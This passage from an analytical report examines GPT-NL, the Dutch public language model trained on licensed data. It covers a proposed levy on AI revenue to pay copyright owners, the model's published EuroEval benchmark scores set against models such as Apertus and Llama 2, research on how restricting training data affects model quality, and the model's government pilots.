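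The unions are more concerned about whether publishers will ask journalists at all. In a dispute over another AI agreement at Mediahuis, which owns the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, the European Federation of Journalists called it unacceptable to use journalists' work without their agreement or payment. GPT-NL's rule requires its team to ask only the copyright owner for permission, so it gives no say to authors who have signed the rights away or never had them.

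### A levy instead of a licence

Keller thinks the revenue share is a good mechanism applied to far too little money. It has a common pool, a formula for dividing it and payments that depend on the income a model earns in use. GPT-NL agreed to pay, but a contract cannot bind the large AI companies that earn most of the revenue. Keller therefore wants a legal levy, with the same three parts, on all commercial use of models trained on publicly available information.

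The size of the base makes a large difference. In another invented example, a 1% levy on €1 billion of AI revenue would raise €10 million, 20 times the suppliers' pool in the earlier one. Keller would also distribute the money more widely than GPT-NL does, to public-interest media, heritage institutions, open platforms and public AI infrastructure as well as copyright owners.

The levy would replace the opt-out in Article 4 with a right to payment that copyright owners could not waive, so a developer could train on a newspaper's public articles without the publisher's consent. Publishers could still negotiate over the use of their articles when a chatbot answers a question, where Keller believes they have more bargaining power. Developers would lose the free use that the exception now gives them, but they could use works whose owners have opted out and would no longer have to detect each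 opt-out.

This could be a good exchange for a small regional publisher. It has little chance of negotiating with a large American developer, and a right to refuse is of little use if the publisher cannot tell whether the developer has respected it. A large publisher with a valuable archive has more to lose, because the power to refuse allows it to ask for a high price. Keller acknowledges that copyright owners have so far opposed such levies, and NDP's call for a licensing market and stronger copyright also conflicts with the idea.

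The idea has support in the Netherlands outside the debate on GPT-NL. In June 2026 the Council for Culture, which advises the government, proposed a "content levy" on generative AI providers operating on the Dutch market (Gore-Langton, 2026, *AI firms should pay artists for their work, culture advisers say*). Collecting societies would distribute the money, and a government-run monitor would track which works end up in training sets. But the Dutch parliament could not carry out Keller's full plan alone, because the opt-out is part of a European directive.

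Charlotte Meindersma, a lawyer specialising in AI and copyright, told reporters that an obligation to pay is legally feasible but it would be difficult to decide what creative work is worth to a model. GPT-NL has this difficulty with a few dozen suppliers, and under a levy it would extend to everyone whose work is online. Some artists also said they would rather keep their work out of AI training than be paid for it. Copyright owners can refuse under GPT-NL's rule but could not under Keller's levy.

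## Whether licensed data is enough for a competitive model

Whether GPT-NL's data is enough depends on what the model has to compete with. Paul Keller compares GPT-NL with other general-purpose models, and argues in Open Future's analysis that a competitive model has to train on as much information as possible, including pages from the open web. The GPT-NL team mainly wants a model that is useful for a few tasks, often on confidential documents. In TNO's progress report, Saskia Lensink says GPT-NL doesn't have to match the world's best models straight away but does have to add value in practice. Vels gives the Public Prosecution Service as an example of an intended user.

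Usefulness on confidential documents is an easier standard to meet, but GPT-NL has rivals there too. An organisation can already keep its documents in-house by running a free model, such as the Swiss Apertus or Alibaba's Qwen, on its own servers. GPT-NL's particular advantage is that its users know where the training text came from, but this can decide an organisation's choice only if the model performs reasonably close to the free ones.

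The dispute over GPT-NL's quality became public in June 2026, when the abrupt loss of access to Anthropic's Fable model started a Dutch debate about dependence on American AI. Some commentators used the debate to attack GPT-NL's presumed performance. Keller noted that nobody with access to GPT-NL had described its performance on the record.

### The project's own targets

According to Keller, the project has used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B as reference points. GPT-3.5 is the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT in 2022, and Llama 2 7B is a small model that Meta released in 2023. Both were several years old by the time the GPT-NL pilots began, so the team was never aiming to match the leading models.

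The team says its model has already outperformed some older models at summarising. Lensink named "ChatGPT-3" in February 2026 and called the result remarkable for GPT-NL's budget. In its March slides, the team named OLMo2, an open American model, and concluded that "quality in yields quality out". Neither claim comes with a score. "ChatGPT-3" could mean GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and is how Computer Weekly read it, or GPT-3.5. Beating GPT-3.5 would meet one of the project's own targets, but beating GPT-3 would be a modest achievement in 2026.

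Lensink explains that the team gives the model longer texts and compares its summaries with verified references. Frank Brinkkemper adds that the team corrects standard benchmarks that do not suit Dutch. These corrections are sensible because developers often make Dutch tests by machine-translating English ones, but the corrected scores are not directly comparable with other models' uncorrected scores.

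### What the published scores measure

*Training Pipeline*, the technical document by de Oliveira Filho and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence. The team tested the base model with EuroEval, a public set of benchmarks for European languages. EuroEval runs each test ten times on resampled data and reports the average with a margin of error, so a large difference is unlikely to come from a lucky draw of questions. For many tasks, the prompt includes a few solved examples to show the model what kind of answer to give.

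| Task | Dutch test | Dutch score | English score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | SQuAD-nl | 51 | 66 |
| Judging whether a sentence is correct | ScaLA-nl | 19 | 17 |
| Factual knowledge | MMLU-nl | 2 | 10 |
| Summarising | WikiLingua-nl | 61 | 67 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | DBRD | 90 | 58 |
| Finding names in a text | CoNLL-nl | 36 | 38 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation | HellaSwag-nl | −2 | 3 |

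These scores use different scales, and some of the English tests are quite different from the Dutch ones. The later debate focused on the first four tasks, which exclude GPT-NL's best and worst Dutch results.

In SQuAD-nl, the model answers a question about a passage that contains the answer. Keller's comparison uses the strict version of the score, which counts only exact matches with the reference answer. In ScaLA-nl, the model classifies a sentence as correct or incorrect Dutch. Each incorrect sentence either lacks a word or has two neighbouring words swapped.

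MMLU-nl consists of multiple-choice exam questions machine-translated from English. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, a score of 2 means GPT-NL gets about 26.5% right, compared with 25% for guessing. ScaLA-nl uses the same scale with two options, so a score of 19 means roughly 60% right.

In WikiLingua-nl, a model summarises a how-to article. BERTScore measures how close the words of its summary are in meaning to those of a reference summary. Almost any Dutch text on the right subject scores fairly high. Keller puts the practical floor at around 61, the level of a small model that cannot summarise Dutch well. GPT-NL scores 61, which De Oliveira Filho and colleagues call "acceptable".

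The near-random knowledge score, which looks like the worst result, matters least for the tasks GPT-NL is meant to do. With retrieval-augmented generation, the software can give a municipal assistant the current price list, so the model doesn't need to have the passport fee stored from training. It still has to find the right line in the list and explain it correctly.

That defence does not apply to the other scores. Summarising and answering questions about a passage are two of GPT-NL's main tasks. SQuAD-nl is the closest of these tests to retrieval-augmented generation, so a score of 51 there is a bigger problem for the project than a score of 2 for exam knowledge.

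### How GPT-NL compares with other models

Edwin Rijgersberg, the NFI's former project leader, compared these results in June 2026 with those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2, a newer French model. Keller reports that at least two of the three beat GPT-NL on each of the four tests, and all three beat it on summarising, although none was designed specifically for Dutch. The comparison is hard to reconcile with the team's claim if "ChatGPT-3" meant GPT-3.5, unless later tuning improved GPT-NL considerably.

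Rijgersberg repeatedly blamed the restrictive data policy, but mainly wanted to know whether GPT-NL was usable as a sovereign alternative. Keller added Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium released in September 2025, to isolate the effect of the policy. Its developers relied on the text and data mining exception, so they used the open web but removed pages whose owners had opted out, even pages collected before the opt-out.

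The version of Apertus with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-NL on all four tests. It scored 41.46 on factual knowledge, which is equivalent to roughly 56% correct answers and about the same as GPT-3.5. Keller chose the base version of Apertus, so neither model in this comparison had been trained to follow instructions.

Keller says that the comparison is not a controlled experiment and that the numbers show a correlation, but then makes the causal claim that GPT-NL's self-imposed policy is "holding the model back". The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that developers can respect opt-outs and still build a model with much better Dutch scores than GPT-NL's.

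### Other explanations for the low scores

Apertus-8B has less than a third of GPT-NL's parameters, which Keller takes as evidence that size cannot explain its lead over GPT-NL. However, its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, more than seven times as many as GPT-NL processed. By the usual rule of thumb, training Apertus-8B took more than twice as much computing.

Some of that difference comes from the data policy, which left the GPT-NL team with much less text to use. A larger collection would have let the team replace repeated text with new text, but it would not have given the team more time on the supercomputer, so they still could not have matched the Apertus training run.

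Llama 2 7B did better than GPT-NL at summarising Dutch, even though only about 0.1% of its training text was Dutch. Meta trained it on about two trillion tokens, nearly the same number as GPT-NL, using roughly a quarter of the computing. A small budget or a shortage of Dutch text therefore cannot easily explain GPT-NL's weaker result. The kind of text it was trained on might explain it, and so might tuning, if Rijgersberg used the version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to follow instructions.

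GPT-NL's English scores also suggest that a lack of Dutch text is not the whole problem. The team had more than three times as much English text as Dutch, but the model still did poorly on English tests of grammar, knowledge and plausible continuations. Much of that English text is old. In one training sample that de Oliveira Filho and colleagues reproduce, scanning software has turned the French word "Société" into "Soci6t6". Modern web pages have many faults too, but they contain current vocabulary and subjects.

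The test format may also have lowered the scores. Several tasks require a single letter or label as the answer, which the team describes as a problem. A base model may have learned the answer and still output something else. During training, the team also used tests that compare the probability the model assigns to each complete answer, so it doesn't have to produce a letter. GPT-NL got about 60% of the easier English science questions and 40% of the harder ones right in those tests, where guessing would give about 25%, so its EuroEval knowledge scores evidently understate what it has learned.

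However, scores on the Dutch continuation test stayed near chance throughout training even when calculated this way, which is surprisingly poor for a model with 26 billion parameters. The team interprets this as a weakness in reasoning. Machine translation of the test or a fault in the set-up could also contribute, so it would be worth having somebody outside the project repeat the test.

The team did a first round of instruction tuning in 2025, although Keller treats it as still to come. The scores in this dispute are from before that round. According to Keller, Rijgersberg expects such tuning to add a little but rarely to change benchmark scores dramatically. Slides from the European research project NARRATE report that instruction tuning makes almost no difference on knowledge benchmarks. It could help more with summarising or answering in the required format, which base models often fail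 at because they do not follow the request.

### Experiments that change the training data

Three sets of experiments come closer to isolating the effect of restricting training data. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), by Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, is the most relevant to Keller's argument. The Swiss group, which includes several of the people behind Apertus, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text with and without the pages whose owners had opted out of crawling. Leaving those pages out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but it reduced performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the best material.

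This is good evidence for the Apertus policy, at least at that size and with the opt-outs in force in January 2025. We can infer little from it about GPT-NL's policy, because removing only opted-out pages leaves most of the web, while the GPT-NL team also leaves out the millions of pages whose owners have said nothing.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues tested a restriction much closer to GPT-NL's in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). They collected eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, mostly English, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained with similar amounts of computing but no such restriction on the text. A model can therefore reach one of GPT-NL's target levels without unlicensed text, at least in English.

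The Common Pile includes ShareAlike text such as Wikipedia, which the GPT-NL team refuses to use. Its makers also found that it produced better models than Common Corpus, an older open collection, when models were trained on the same number of tokens. The GPT-NL team took English text and code from Common Corpus. Some of GPT-NL's weakness may therefore come from its choice of open texts, which the team could improve without giving up its legal principles.

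In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues from the Norwegian Mímir project trained Norwegian models on collections with and without copyrighted books and newspapers. Adding both tended to improve results across a range of Norwegian tasks, while fiction seemed to make them worse. That supports the GPT-NL team's decision to put so much effort into the newspaper agreement. But the Norwegian researchers added the newspapers to a collection that already contained web text, so their results do not show that newspapers can replace web text.

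Keller argues that the open web supplies a range of subjects and styles that news archives and government records cannot, however large they are. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it for Dutch. A researcher could train two small models with the same settings and number of tokens, one on GPT-NL's Dutch text and the other on a mixture of that text and Dutch web pages whose owners have not opted out. Anyone could run this test with the public corpus, but only the GPT-NL team could include the newspaper archives.

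The GPT-NL team told Privacy First that it was sometimes tempted to drop its principles, because more data often means better performance. It said that working within TNO helped because not every choice had to make commercial sense. TNO does not appear to have published a direct reply to Keller's or Rijgersberg's comparison.

### How well other models handle Dutch

GPT-NL also has to compete with models that have improved since the team chose its targets. In a presentation to the Taalunie, the Dutch-Flemish language organisation, Lensink and Tanguy Coenen of the Flemish research institute imec showed that most large language models already understand and write Dutch quite well. *Dutch Needs Its Own AI Models* (Van der Meulen, 2026), which describes the presentation, adds that these models struggle with Dutch and Flemish culture because most of their training text is in other languages.

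If that is right, the four tests in the June dispute do not cover the area where GPT-NL should be strongest. An American exam question translated into Dutch does not test whether a model can explain how a water board works or what a local nickname in a regional newspaper refers to. Decades of regional news and council records ought to help GPT-NL with such questions, but no one has yet tested it on them.

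NARRATE tested models' knowledge of the Netherlands and Belgium, but apparently didn't include GPT-NL. Mistral's models scored close to random, while Qwen and Google's Gemma scored higher. Some models with 3 billion parameters beat Mistral models with 24 billion, and the project concluded that the mix of training data mattered more than size. A European developer's models can evidently do badly on local knowledge even without GPT-NL's licensing rules. NARRATE also found that models knew much less about Belgian statistics and government than about subjects covered in books. GPT-NL's training data contains an unusually large amount of material on Dutch statistics and government.

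The newest European alternative is Prelude 9B, a base model from OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium of universities, research centres and companies. According to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026), the model processed about ten trillion tokens, a fifth of them in 34 languages other than English. If those languages had equal shares, Dutch would account for about 59 billion tokens, far fewer than the roughly 447 billion that GPT-NL processed, counting repeats.

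Prelude was among the strongest open models that OpenEuroLLM compared in its own tests of multilingual tasks. A good average across many languages does not guarantee good Dutch, and Prelude has not yet been trained to follow instructions. But anyone may use it commercially for free, and it can handle 256,000 tokens at once. GPT-NL's original limit is 4,096, although its developers have worked on extending it to 16,000 or 32,000. That difference could matter more than a few benchmark points to an office that wants to summarise a long case file.

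### The pilots

Benchmarks cannot show whether GPT-NL is useful in a particular office. In *Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid* (2026), van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues at TNO recommend testing models in the actual task in addition to using benchmarks, and note that there are still no independent methods for assessing language models. The GPT-NL pilots test the model in this way, and TNO's progress report describes five of them.

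The best-known trial of GPT-NL involves Gem, a chatbot that nearly 30 municipalities use to answer residents' questions. It had almost 70,000 conversations in 2024. Digital Government's *AI model GPT-NL to start trial with virtual assistant Gem* (2026) reports that ICTU, an organisation that runs digital projects for the Dutch government, has connected GPT-NL to its AI systems for the trial. According to Security Delta, Gem did not previously use generative AI, which limited what it could do and made it more expensive to maintain. If Gem improves, that would therefore show that GPT-NL is better than an older kind of chatbot, but not that it is better than other language models.

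Two pilots make a more demanding comparison. The first compares GPT-NL with the best model currently used in HIP, an assistant that helps civil servants write letters in clear language, for example about debts and benefits. The second involves an assistant that the Ministry of the Interior is building to answer questions from information on the government website Overheid.nl. The team compares GPT-NL's answers with those of the commercial model now in use. If GPT-NL does about as well in both pilots, its low benchmark scores will matter much less to government customers.

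The NFI is training GPT-NL further on forensic data to see whether it classifies evidence better than the institute's present models. Much of any improvement could come from this extra training rather than from the licensed data. TNO's own pilot involves running the model on internal servers for classified or privacy-sensitive work. Its staff use Microsoft's Copilot unless there is a reason not to, and TNO wants GPT-NL for those exceptions.

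ICTU expected to share results from the Gem trial after the summer of 2026, but by early December neither ICTU nor the other pilot partners appear to have published any. Several of them also have a stake in a favourable outcome, since TNO and the NFI are building the model and the organisations funding the studies want its development to continue. Van der Weide and colleagues propose a public ranking based on government users' experiences with open and European models. If the HIP and Overheid.nl teams published their comparisons there, including the questions and the competing models' answers, outsiders could check whether GPT-NL is good enough for its intended work.
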